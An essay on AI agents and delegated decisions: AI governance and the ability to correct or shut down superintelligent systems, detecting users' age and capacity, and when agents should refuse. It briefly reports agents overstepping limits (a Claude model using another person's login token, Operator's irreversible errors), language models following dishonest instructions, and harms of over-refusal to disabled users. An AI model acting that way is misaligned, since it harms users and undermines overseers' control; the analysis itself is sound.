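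Jean-Jacques Rousseau took a stricter view in *The Social Contract* (1762). He held that a people can transfer power but not its will, so it can appoint officials to carry out laws but has to make the laws itself. He thought a people that promised only to obey would cease to be a people. He therefore rejected even elected lawmakers, though few modern states could function without them, and thought the English were free only while they were voting. On his view, an AI could run the tax office, but neither an AI nor a parliament could set taxes.

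Rousseau's best argument is that even if every adult could give away his own freedom, he couldn't give away his children's. Kant similarly thought that one generation could not bind the next to a fixed set of doctrines. So if every citizen voted tomorrow to put an AI in charge forever, people born afterward would not have agreed to it. Feinberg's defense of voluntary choices doesn't justify binding them, because it covers only what people do with their own lives.

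Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, could legitimately hold even limited power to govern. Democracies already delegate power to unelected experts, such as central bankers. Rost argues this works because legislatures can monitor the experts, judge their performance and take the power back. Most voters can't follow a central bank's models, but they can see whether prices are rising. If a superintelligent AI caused a recession and said it was preventing a worse one in 20 years, people might have no way to check.

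Rost sets six requirements: legitimacy, accountability, the ability to correct or shut down the system, freedom from domination, limits on its scope, and resilience. He finds that such an AI would fail four of them. Better institutions might fix two of the failures, by limiting what the AI may decide and by preparing for its breakdown. The other two, which are harder to fix, are that citizens couldn't understand the reasons for the decisions that governed them and would be subject to a power they couldn't effectively challenge. On the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, a slave with a kind master is still dominated, and so are citizens under a power like this, even if the AI never abuses it.

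Under Raz's test, citizens could follow the AI because of its results without understanding its reasoning, but Rost argues that they would still need to judge those results independently. His framework is demanding, because a proposal fails if it misses any one of six requirements, and he admits that existing institutions don't satisfy all six perfectly. He also argues, without relying on these requirements, that courts, elections and audits could all fail together with a superintelligent AI. They normally back each other up when one fails, but they all depend on people being able to tell what the AI is doing.

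A people could also lose control without voting to give it up. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) argues that people can't be collectively self-determining if those who exercise power over them lack the authority to do so. He notes that people already rely on digital platforms whose search and recommendation algorithms shape what they see, and nobody elected the companies that run these platforms.

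Mill saw a similar danger in bureaucracy. He thought that if a bureaucracy took in all the ablest people and did everything for the public, the public would become too inexperienced to criticize or check it. This danger would grow as the bureaucracy got better at its work. His example was Russia, where the Czar could send any official to Siberia but couldn't govern without the officials or against their will. Similarly, a parliament that had let AI run its pension system for 30 years would clearly still have the right to switch it off, but might have nobody left who could calculate a pension. To avoid this, it would have to keep paying some officials to do the work without AI, which would look wasteful in any year it didn't need them.

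## Can an AI system tell that a user lacks capacity?

AI systems can pick up signs that a user is a child or that an adult's memory is failing, but there is little evidence so far that they can tell when someone lacks capacity for a particular decision. Age is easier to judge because everyone has a date of birth that can be checked, whereas no document shows whether a 72-year-old woman understands what her shopping agent does. Incapacity is also rare among ordinary users, so even a detector that was right 90% of the time would mostly flag people who have capacity.

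### What software can observe

The law presumes that an adult has capacity and treats capacity as specific to each decision. An assessor therefore can't rely on a person's age or diagnosis and needs to talk to them about the choice itself.

An AI agent mostly has a user's messages, habits and account data to go on. If the same coat is ordered twice from her account, the record looks the same if she forgot the first order, if she wanted a spare or a present for her sister, or if her daughter was using the account.

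Software has one advantage over a doctor who sees a user for 20 minutes, because it may have two years of her messages. Those could show that she used to compare prices and no longer does, or that she has started to repeat her questions. That would be good evidence that something has changed, though not that she lacks capacity for a particular decision.

### How ChatGPT guesses a user's age

On January 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rolling out a system that estimates ChatGPT users' ages. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system bases its estimate on how long an account has existed, when and how the user is active, and what age the user gave. The help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics a user talks about. If the system estimates that someone is under 18, ChatGPT limits content such as graphic violence and sexual role play.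 ChatGPT also applies these limits by default when OpenAI isn't confident about a user's age.

An adult whom the model wrongly classifies as a teenager can appeal through an outside company, Persona, by taking a live selfie or uploading an identity document. In Italy, Persona may ask for both. Persona deletes the selfie and any document within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI then stops predicting that user's age.

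Age prediction began to matter more in August 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a version for users aged 13 to 17, with study tools and stricter limits on how the chatbot talks about itself. OpenAI automatically gives this version to anyone its model predicts is under 18. Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected to finish the worldwide rollout within two weeks. Predictions can change, so an adult who has used ChatGPT for years may get an email about being moved to the teen version.

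The Wall Street Journal reported that the system had classed minors as adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder repeats this figure and says about 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week. At that error rate, about 12 million of them would get the adult version. Keegan explains in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* that the errors worried people at the company because it planned to let adults generate erotic content. OpenAI later postponed that feature indefinitely.

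The system also mistakes adults for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes paying adults stuck in the teen version, but doesn't give a count. Treating doubtful cases as teenagers catches more minors but misclassifies more adults, so it is hard to judge the system's accuracy from the 12% figure without a figure for adults too.

After the August launch, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, tested the system with several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* reports that testers wrote as young teenagers for seven days, sending about 1,000 prompts about subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. None of the accounts moved to the teen version, even after testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT repeated that age in its replies.

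A week may be too short a test for a model that relies partly on an account's history. But OpenAI says it chooses the safer version when it is unsure, and a supposed 19-year-old who claims to be 13 should raise some doubt. OpenAI disputed the institute's wider report, but the objection that ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes concerns parental controls, not this test. If the result is typical, a 15-year-old who enters a false birth date has a good chance of keeping the adult version.

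### A thousand chats with five chatbots

The institute's testers found that ChatGPT could state a user's age correctly while the account stayed in the adult version. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (Figueira et al., 2026), an earlier study, found much the same in 1,050 test chats with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity between December 2025 and January 2026.

Researchers wrote prompts to suit children of 5, 7, 9 and 11, with matching spelling, and others to suit teenagers and adults. Some of the children's prompts stated the age, such as "i am 9 years old." Others only hinted at it through a school math problem or a favorite television show. After each prompt, the researchers asked the chatbot to estimate the user's age. They ended every chat by asking for a short poem about dogs, to check whether the chatbot had blocked them.

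| What the child had written | Estimates that correctly put the child under 13 |
|---|---|
| One hint | 19% |
| Six hints in the same chat | 42% |
| One direct statement of age | 93% |
| Direct statements after the six hints | 99% |

Hints worked far better for the youngest children. After six hints, the chatbots judged the 5-year-old to be under 13 in 10 of 15 chats, but the 11-year-old in only one of 15. They correctly identified adults 99% of the time in the longer chats, but a chatbot that assumed everyone was an adult would have scored 100%.

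No chatbot blocked the user in any of the 720 chats written as if by a child. All five companies' policies barred children under 13, though Google let them use Gemini with a parent's consent. In two chats, the chatbot suggested having a trusted adult nearby or talking to one, but didn't mention parental consent.

The chatbots could have done more. Figueira and colleagues instructed a Gemini 3 model to keep a running estimate of the user's age and to end the chat once it was confident that the user was under 13. It ended 59 of the 60 chats in which the child directly gave an age or school grade.

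The researchers suspect "willful ignorance," partly because some chatbots used slang and emojis while insisting that the user wasn't a child. That may go too far, because language models often copy the style of their input. Still, companies have a reason not to find out whether a user is a child. The US children's online privacy law applies to a general service only if it has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting a child's data, so a company that acts on a guess about age may take on duties it would otherwise avoid.

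The study used logged-out sessions, which gave OpenAI's account-based system little information, and researchers rather than children wrote the prompts. Still, it shows that a product may not act on what its model can infer about a user.

### Signs of dementia in speech and writing

Researchers have also trained software to detect dementia from the way people talk. In the ADReSS Challenge, a 2020 competition, teams worked with recordings of 156 people describing a drawing of a boy stealing cookies in a kitchen. Half of the speakers had Alzheimer's disease, which tends to make people pause more and use vaguer words. The best system was tested on 48 of the speakers and classified about 90% of them correctly.

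Predicting who will develop Alzheimer's is harder. In 2024, Amini and colleagues tried to predict which of 166 people with mild cognitive impairment would progress to Alzheimer's within six years. They used interview transcripts from the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed families in Massachusetts for decades. Their model was right 78.5% of the time. Predicting that everyone would progress would have been right 54% of the time, since 90 of the 166 did.

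In January 2026, researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, described a set of AI agents that search doctors' notes for signs of cognitive problems. In a test where half the patients had such signs, the agents found 91% of the cases. In a second test, where the proportion was closer to that in ordinary practice, they found only 62%, though they rarely flagged anyone wrongly.

These systems had far more information than a shopping agent does. The speakers in the competition all described the same picture, and the notes came from doctors who had met their patients. A shopping agent may get only a short message, such as "more detergent pls," with some of the words changed by autocorrect. A user who is tired, drunk or using a second language can also write like someone who is confused.

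### From diagnosis to decision

Even a system that detected Alzheimer's perfectly could not reliably tell whether a user lacked capacity. In 2011, Sessums and colleagues reviewed studies of whether patients could make medical decisions. About 54% of those with Alzheimer's lacked capacity, as did 20% of those with mild cognitive impairment and about 3% of healthy older people. A system that assumed everyone with Alzheimer's lacked capacity would therefore be wrong about nearly half of them. The figures would probably differ for shopping decisions, but some people with Alzheimer's would still have the capacity to make them.

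Doctors don't set a very high standard for software to beat. The same review found that clinicians recognized only 42% of the patients who lacked capacity. In a 1997 study by Marson and colleagues, five doctors watched recorded interviews with 29 people who had mild Alzheimer's and agreed about their capacity only 56% of the time.

That disagreement is also a problem for anyone building a detector. Developers can train an age predictor on people whose birth dates they know, but they have to train a capacity detector on experts' opinions. If the experts disagree about mild cases, high accuracy may only mean that the software's results match the opinions of whoever labeled the data.

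Studies in which AI judges capacity itself are much harder to find. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) examined a related task, judging how much support people with neurodevelopmental disorders need. The language models reproduced the inconsistency of human experts. Their self-reported intellectual humility averaged 41, against 29 for the experts, but humility was unrelated to consistency. So a chatbot that readily admits it may be wrong isn't necessarily a more reliable assessor.

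Software would probably get better evidence by asking the woman to explain in her own words what the agent will do than by analyzing her typing. A wrong answer would reveal a misunderstanding, but a good answer is less conclusive because she may be repeating what the agent told her without understanding it, or a nephew may be typing for her.

### A proposal to certify capacity for assisted dying

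The most extreme proposal for automating these judgments comes from the Australian euthanasia campaigner Philip Nitschke. *AI and the Right to Die*, by the blogger rawveg, reports that in January 2026 he announced he was developing software to replace psychiatrists in deciding whether someone seeking assisted dying has capacity. The software would interview the person and answer yes or no, and anyone it turned down could not appeal within the system. Nitschke argues that psychiatrists often disagree about the same patient.

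The 1997 study suggests that he is right about the disagreement. But consistent software could still misjudge the same kind of patient every time, and the results of Wodziński and colleagues cast some doubt on whether software would be consistent at all. A doctor who knows the patient may also notice things that a program could miss in an interview, such as a treatable depression or a relative who does all the talking.

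Nobody could correct a wrong "yes" afterward, and no professional would have to answer for it. Software could address part of Nitschke's complaint with much less risk by asking every patient the same questions and giving the recording to doctors, who would still judge capacity.

### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose 1,000 people ask an AI agent to manage their savings, and 20 of them lack capacity for that decision. A detector is right 90% of the time, both about people who lack capacity and about people who have it. It flags 18 of the 20. It also flags 10% of the other 980, or 98 people. The share of flags that are correct is:

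18 / (18 + 98) ≈ 16%

So about five in six of the people the detector flags can decide for themselves. It is more useful for ruling out incapacity, since only two of the 884 people it doesn't flag lack capacity.

The result depends heavily on how common incapacity is. In a clinic where 500 of 1,000 patients lacked capacity, the same detector would flag 450 people correctly and 50 wrongly, so 90% of its flags would be right. Half of the speakers in the ADReSS Challenge had Alzheimer's, so the winning score is weak evidence of how well such a system would do with a company's ordinary customers.

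For at least half of the flags among the savers to be right, the detector could wrongly flag no more than 18 of the 980 people with capacity, so it would have to judge about 98% of them correctly. A developer can usually get closer to that by making the detector more cautious about flagging people, but it will then miss more of the people who lack capacity.

A second check would help if it made different mistakes. Suppose another detector, also right 90% of the time, examined the 116 people the first had flagged. If its errors were unrelated to the first detector's, it would confirm about 16 of the 18 correct flags and 10 of the 98 wrong ones, so about 62% of the remaining flags would be right. But two programs that read the same messages will tend to make the same mistakes. Both could flag a man who struggles for words after a stroke, even though he understands his savings well. A conversation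 with him about the savings would be a much better second check.

### What each mistake costs

The two people whom the detector misses could lose their savings. A wrong flag may delay a user by a few seconds if it only prompts a question, but if it freezes her card, she could be unable to buy food. The right balance between missed cases and wrong flags therefore depends on the decision and on what follows a flag. A higher rate of missed cases is acceptable for an agent that buys detergent than for one that trades shares.

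A wrong flag for incapacity is also harder to clear than a wrong guess about age. An adult mistakenly placed in ChatGPT's teen version can send a selfie to confirm their age. But a 40-year-old night worker who is flagged because her 4 a.m. messages are full of typos and repeated questions has no document that proves she can manage her money. She might have to find a doctor and pay for an assessment, even though the law already presumes she has capacity.

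Wrong flags would also be more common for some people, such as those with a learning disability or a speech disorder, who are more likely to write in ways that look like confusion. The UN disability committee already objects that capacity tests in practice single out disabled people, and a detector running in the background could do this to far more of them without their knowledge. Being told by an app that one may have dementia is upsetting even if the app is wrong.

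To find the 20 people, the company would have to analyze the messages of all 1,000. Biometric Update similarly criticizes OpenAI's age prediction, which examines how people use ChatGPT and gathers ever more data about them. One user quoted by TechRadar threatened to cancel a subscription if OpenAI asked for a selfie. A guess about dementia is even more sensitive than one about age. An insurer or a relative hoping to take control of someone's money might want it. A dishonest seller could also use it to find customers who are likely to forget what they have already bought.

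These objections are weaker when the user has asked for the monitoring. The 72-year-old could ask her agent now, while she has capacity, to watch for changes in how she shops and tell her daughter about them. She could choose what it may look at and who else may see the results. The agent could also compare her later behavior with her habits from this year, so it would be less likely to mistake lifelong bad spelling for a sign of memory loss.

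## When should an AI system refuse a decision it is offered?

An AI agent should refuse a decision outright only when the user has no right to delegate it, or when going ahead would probably cause serious harm that a smaller step can't prevent. In most other cases it can take a smaller step, such as asking a question, explaining a risk, limiting the job or waiting a few days. Lawyers and brokers already work under similar rules.

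Suppose the 72-year-old with early dementia tells her AI agent to send $9,000 to a man she met online last month. She may be helping a real friend, she may have misunderstood what the agent will do, or the man may be a swindler. Refusing outright would be wrong in the first case, and in the second she may only need an explanation.

### When human agents may say no

A human agent can turn down a job for any reason, because agency requires the agent's consent. An agent who has accepted can also quit later, though that may breach a contract. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a nephew who resigns after his aunt has lost capacity must notify both her and her guardian or another agent named in the document. If there is no guardian or other agent, he must notify her and someone such as her caregiver or a public agency. An AI agent that stops paying her electricity bill should likewise make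 sure that someone who can pay it knows.

Agents generally have to follow lawful instructions, even foolish ones, until they quit. In 2018 swindlers persuaded Fiona Philipp to have Barclays send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. The UK Supreme Court held in 2023 that the bank had no duty to stop the payments, because she had clearly ordered them herself and it wasn't the bank's job to judge whether they were wise. Since October 2024, British banks have been allowed to delay a payment by up to 72 more hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

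American lawyers have a more detailed rule. On February 9, 2026, the American Bar Association (ABA) rewrote Model Rule 1.14, replacing the term "diminished capacity" with "decision-making limitations." A client has such limitations if, even with suitable support, she has substantial difficulty understanding or evaluating information, or making or communicating decisions. State Bar of Michigan's *Proposed Amendments to Michigan Rule of Professional Conduct 1.14 and Its Comments* (2026) reproduces the new text.

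The lawyer's main duty to such a client is to adapt. He must keep an ordinary lawyer-client relationship with her as far as reasonably possible, which means taking instructions from her, not her daughter. He might use plainer language, or meet her in a familiar place at a time of day when she finds it easier to decide.

He may go further and act to protect her only if she has these limitations, is at risk of substantial harm, and can't adequately deal with the risk herself. Even then, he should intrude as little as possible, for example by agreeing on a period for her to reconsider or talking to her family. He shouldn't ordinarily rely on a diagnosis alone, and he has to tell her what he has done.

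The ABA's rule is not binding until a state adopts it. No state had adopted it when the ABA Journal published *Model Rules changes aim to help avoid ableism when representing clients*, although Maryland had revised its own rule similarly in 2023. Several states were considering the new text by June, according to Bloomberg Government's *ABA, State Bars Urging Attorneys to Pivot From Guardianships* (2026).

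### When brokers may hold a payment

FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms, lets them pause some payments and trades under its rule *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults*. The rule covers customers aged 65 and over, and younger adults who the firm reasonably believes can't protect their own interests because of an impairment. To pause a payment or trade, the firm must also reasonably believe that someone is exploiting the customer, has done so or will try to, for example by deceiving her or misusing a power of attorney.

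A firm that pauses a payment must start reviewing the facts immediately. Within two business days, it must give its reason to everyone authorized to use the account and to the customer's trusted contact, except anyone it suspects. FINRA explains that firms must make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact from each customer. The hold can last 15 business days, plus 10 if the review supports the suspicion and another 30 if the firm has also reported it to a state authority or a court. The rule permits holds but doesn't require them.

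Suppose a healthy 70-year-old woman sells her shares to open a bakery that her whole family expects to fail. Her broker has no grounds to put the sale on hold, because nobody is exploiting her. Her lawyer can advise against the bakery but can't take protective action, because that is allowed only when a client has difficulty making decisions, and she has none. The broker's rule depends on someone else's wrongdoing, so a broker can pause a payment even by a customer who has full capacity.

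The $9,000 payment could raise a concern about capacity or about fraud, and an AI agent should assess them separately, because a woman who can explain the payment perfectly may still be the victim of a fraud.

Holds may soon become more common. In August, FINRA (2026) proposed letting firms delay a transaction for up to 10 business days if they reasonably suspect fraud, whatever the customer's age. The proposal would also raise the maximum hold for older and vulnerable customers from 55 business days to 145, or about 29 weeks. The Securities and Exchange Commission took comments until September 30 (FINRA, *SEC Greenlights Rule Change on Bulk Investment Adviser Orders Approval*, 2026). In November, the Senate passed a bill that would let mutual funds pause suspicious withdrawals by older investors, and advisers' groups were pressing the White House to sign it (Almazora, *Senate passes elder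 fraud bill letting mutual funds pause redemptions*, 2026).

The American Securities Association, an industry group, supports short delays but objects to "months-long freezes," according to InvestmentNews' *American Securities Association urges tweaks to FINRA elder‑fraud proposal*. The group has a point, because a broker who wrongly suspected an 85-year-old's new husband could keep her from her own money for more than six months if the authorities were slow to clear him.

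### Smaller steps than refusal

An AI agent has several options before it refuses, and the right one depends on what may be wrong.

| What may be wrong | What the agent should try | When it should refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction is unclear | Ask what the user means | Rarely |
| The user doesn't know an important fact | Explain it and ask her to confirm | Rarely, if only she bears the risk |
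| The user may not understand the job | Explain it simply, have her describe it in her own words, and offer a smaller budget or a shorter period | If she still doesn't understand and could lose a lot |
| Someone may be deceiving or pressuring her | Delay the payment and involve a person she trusts | If the signs of fraud remain strong |
| The user is a minor | Suggest purchases for a parent to approve | If no parent has allowed purchases |
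| The choice belongs to someone else | Ask for that person's permission | If the permission doesn't come |
| The law reserves the choice for the user | Give information and hand the choice back | Always, but only for the choice itself |

If an American voter asks an AI to fill in her ballot, for example, the AI should explain each measure and let her mark the ballot herself.

Confirmation is the most common of these steps. It works well when the user has made a slip but badly against fraud, because a swindler can tell the victim to expect the question. Barclays telephoned Philipp to check her payments, and she confirmed them. A delay works better against fraud because it gives the victim time to talk to someone else or notice a flaw in the story, but it would be a poor response to a heating bill due today.

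A user who chooses in advance whom the agent should contact would do well to name two people. If a nephew is pressing her for money, for example, an agent that reports only to him would make things worse.

The agent could first tell her that it is about to send the $9,000 and that she probably can't get it back. It could then ask how she knows the man and what the money is for. If she has never met him in person and he needs the money urgently for a customs fee, the agent should hold the payment, tell her why and suggest that she call her daughter.

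How far an agent should go also depends on how often its suspicions are right. In the earlier example of 1,000 savers, the detector flagged 18 people who lacked capacity and 98 who had it. Suppose a response saves each person who lacks capacity an amount *b* and costs each wrongly flagged person an amount *c*. It does more good than harm if:

18*b* > 98*c*, or *b* > 5.4*c*

A question that takes ten seconds passes this test easily. If freezing an account costs a wrongly flagged person $200 in late fees, the freeze has to save each person who lacks capacity more than about $1,090. If it prevents the loss only half the time, the loss at stake has to be more than about $2,180. The threshold for a freeze should be higher still, because this calculation leaves out how insulting a false suspicion is.

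An agent may also need to question a request that breaks no rule. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that someone carries out without thinking. They warn that a model's bias toward following instructions and pleasing people may make it less likely to challenge a request. They want agents to notice when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to query or to have a human check.

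This is especially important when one agent passes work to another. The woman's agent might hand the $9,000 payment to a program that receives only an amount and an account number. Her agent has her messages about the man, so it has to raise the question before passing the payment on.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, requires the assistant and the user to share a clear understanding of which tasks the assistant may do, what it may spend, and when it has to stop and ask. Before booking a business trip to London, for example, the assistant proposes a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours. It can't go beyond what the user agreed to, even if that seems best for her. Every agreement must have a time limit, after which the assistant stops until someone confirms a new agreement.

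The assistant should also prefer actions it can undo. If a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, it should offer to archive them instead. If the user seems to have made a mistake, it should ask before taking any action with serious consequences. But OpenAI warns against asking about trivial things, because people may get into the habit of confirming everything.

These rules deal with misunderstandings and don't require the assistant to judge whether the user is competent. If a request seems against her interests, the assistant may politely push back, but it should respect her final decision. It should refuse only when the rules that rank above her instructions require it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* connects this ranking to the value the company places on human autonomy and intellectual freedom.

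That is close to the law's presumption that adults have capacity, and it seems right for most users. But once the 72-year-old has said yes a second time, little prevents the payment. The time limit helps her more, because it stops an agent she has forgotten about.

OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17. They commit ChatGPT to putting teenagers' safety first, encouraging them to seek support offline, being open about what they can expect, and treating them neither as adults nor with condescension. ChatGPT should also take extra care with subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and requests to keep unsafe behavior secret. All of this concerns conversations, and the announcement gives much less guidance on what an agent should do if, for example, a 15-year-old asks it to spend his wages.

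Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its model Claude leaves more to the model's judgment. If a user wants help with something legal that endangers only her, Claude should generally favor her autonomy. Claude should adapt to signs that a user is a minor, but it shouldn't assume someone is a minor from inconclusive hints. The constitution suggests that the best time to pause for human confirmation is usually right before a destructive action.

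Anthropic's constitution accepts any reliance on Claude that the user would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it. Claude can give emotional support to someone who relies on it for that, but should also help her find other people to turn to. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec similarly discourages emotional reliance on the assistant. Anthropic's test is good in principle, but it isn't easy to tell what a user would endorse, so the assistant will often have to ask.

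The constitution also requires Claude to be open about declining, and not to do a worse job while pretending to do its best. Any agent should follow this rule. If the 72-year-old's agent ignored her instruction to pay the $9,000 without telling her, she would believe she had sent it. If the man was a real friend in trouble, she wouldn't know to help him some other way.

### What agents have done in tests

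OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow its rules. Some early evidence comes from the system card, or safety report, for Operator, a web agent that OpenAI launched in January 2025 and has since retired. Operator declined banking transactions and high-stakes decisions, such as whether to accept a job applicant. In a trial of 100 tasks without safeguards, it made 13 mistakes, five of them serious or irreversible, such as emailing the wrong person. In a separate test of about 600 tasks involving risky actions, it asked for confirmation 92% of the time.

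Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that the model sometimes took risky actions without asking first. In one case, it used a login token that it had reason to know belonged to someone else. Newer models have since replaced it and may ask more reliably. But developers will probably keep facing this problem, because training an agent to finish tasks can also teach it not to stop and ask.

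HumanAgencyBench, which Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues released in September 2025, tests whether AI assistants support people's control over their own lives. One language model wrote messages from imaginary users, and another graded the replies of 20 assistants. The test has 500 messages for each of six behaviors, including asking clarifying questions and encouraging users to learn.

One of the six, "Defer Important Decisions," covers users who ask the assistant to make a major choice for them. "Defer" here means leaving the decision with the user. An assistant scores well if it does this after helping the user think, and loses points if it simply chooses.

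Sturgeon and colleagues found that the models gave low to moderate support to users' control across the six behaviors, and that this support varied widely between companies. Anthropic's models scored best overall but worst at avoiding attempts to change users' values. More capable models didn't consistently score higher. All 20 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to the assistants people use now.

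Handing the choice back may not always be the better reply. Suppose a woman has compared two job offers for a month and asks a chatbot which to take. She wants advice, and she still has to accept the job herself. A chatbot that insists only she can decide would neither help her nor tell her anything new. Handing the choice back makes more sense for an agent that can send the acceptance letter. The agent should give its opinion if she wants one and leave the sending to her.

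A clearer reason to refuse is that delegation can make people more dishonest. Nils Köbis and colleagues tested this in 13 studies with more than 8,000 people, published in Nature in September 2025 as *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In the basic task, participants reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only 12% to 16% were honest when they instead set a machine's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

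In other studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human or a language model to report die rolls or income for tax. Depending on the task, human agents followed fully dishonest instructions about 25% to 40% of the time, while the language models did so about 60% to 95% of the time. Telling the models not to cheat made them comply less often but usually didn't stop them entirely. A specific ban on cheating in that task, placed in the user's message, worked better than a general appeal to ethics.

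The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are long outdated, and current models may refuse more often. The finding about goals is likely to hold for longer because it concerns people. Participants who moved the setting toward profit never had to tell the machine to lie, so a rule against following dishonest instructions would not have applied. A user who tells an agent to "get me the biggest refund you can" also sets a goal without telling it to lie. The agent should look for every deduction the user is entitled to, ask for the receipts and refuse to invent deductions.

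### The case against refusing

Refusals would do the most harm to people who already struggle to get help. Shannon Cogan of Disability Rights California told ABA Journal that disabled people face continual stigma about whether they can make their own decisions, and that lawyers may judge a client's capacity too quickly. *ABA Adopts Groundbreaking Amendments to Model Rule 1.14* (2026) presents the new rule as a response to the discrimination disabled people face when looking for a lawyer. AI agents could add to that discrimination. A man whose speech is slurred after a stroke may use an agent because telephoning his bank exhausts him. If the agent refuses, he has to make the call anyway or rely on a relative.

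The history of the lawyers' rule supports this worry. The State Bar of Michigan document explains that some lawyers treat guardianship as the preferred protective action because Michigan's existing rule names it as an example. The ABA removed such examples from the main text of its rule. An AI company that gave refusal as its main example of caution could likewise expect its models to refuse too much.

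An agent can refuse one decision and keep helping with the rest. If it isn't clear that the 72-year-old understands share trading, her agent can decline to trade shares for her but still buy her food and pay her electricity bill. In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 generally requires businesses to make reasonable adjustments for disabled customers, so a company that refused a disabled customer without first trying a simpler explanation might be breaking the law.

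Another objection is that refusals make companies the judges of who is competent. Lawyers had a version of this argument while the ABA was drafting its rule. A comment in the New York State Bar Association's *Memo from COSAC to ABA Re Possible Amendments to Rule 1.14* (2025) proposed deleting the word "reasoned" from a description of clients' choices. It argued that lawyers shouldn't have to evaluate the reasoning of clients with limitations, since other clients are free to make unreasoned decisions. The ABA's final text still refers to "reasoned, informed choices."

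The objection is stronger against an AI company than against a lawyer. A lawyer owes the client loyalty and has usually met her. The company may have incentives unrelated to whether she understands. A commission on her purchases would give it a reason to let everything through, while fear of a lawsuit would give it a reason to refuse too much.

A company can avoid much of this by setting limits that don't depend on who the user is. It could hold every first payment above $1,000 to a new recipient for 24 hours, regardless of the user's age or typing ability. The 40-year-old night worker would have the inconvenience of waiting a day to pay a new plumber, but nobody would have judged her mental capacity. FINRA's proposed delay would partly do this because it covers customers of any age, but it still requires a suspicion of fraud.

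Sometimes a company will still have to act on a suspicion about one user. It could adopt the safeguards in the brokers' rule by promptly telling her the reason, having a named human review the case and setting a date when the hold ends. It should also give her a quick way to challenge the hold, since she may need the money before the review ends.

Finally, people may turn to something worse when an agent refuses them. A 15-year-old boy can enter a false birth date, and a woman who can't get an agent to trade for her may give her password to a nephew. There seems to be little evidence on how often this happens. This possibility doesn't justify helping someone cheat, just as a taxi driver can't excuse driving a getaway car by saying that another driver would have done it. It matters more when the user is risking only his own money. If an agent refuses to put all of a man's savings into one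 company, he may find an app that also lends him money to buy more. He would probably be better off with an agent that explains the risk, offers to start with a tenth of the savings, and then follows his decision.

The alternative to an agent isn't always worse, though. If the 72-year-old's agent won't send the $9,000, she may go to her bank, where a clerk can ask her about the man and see how she answers.
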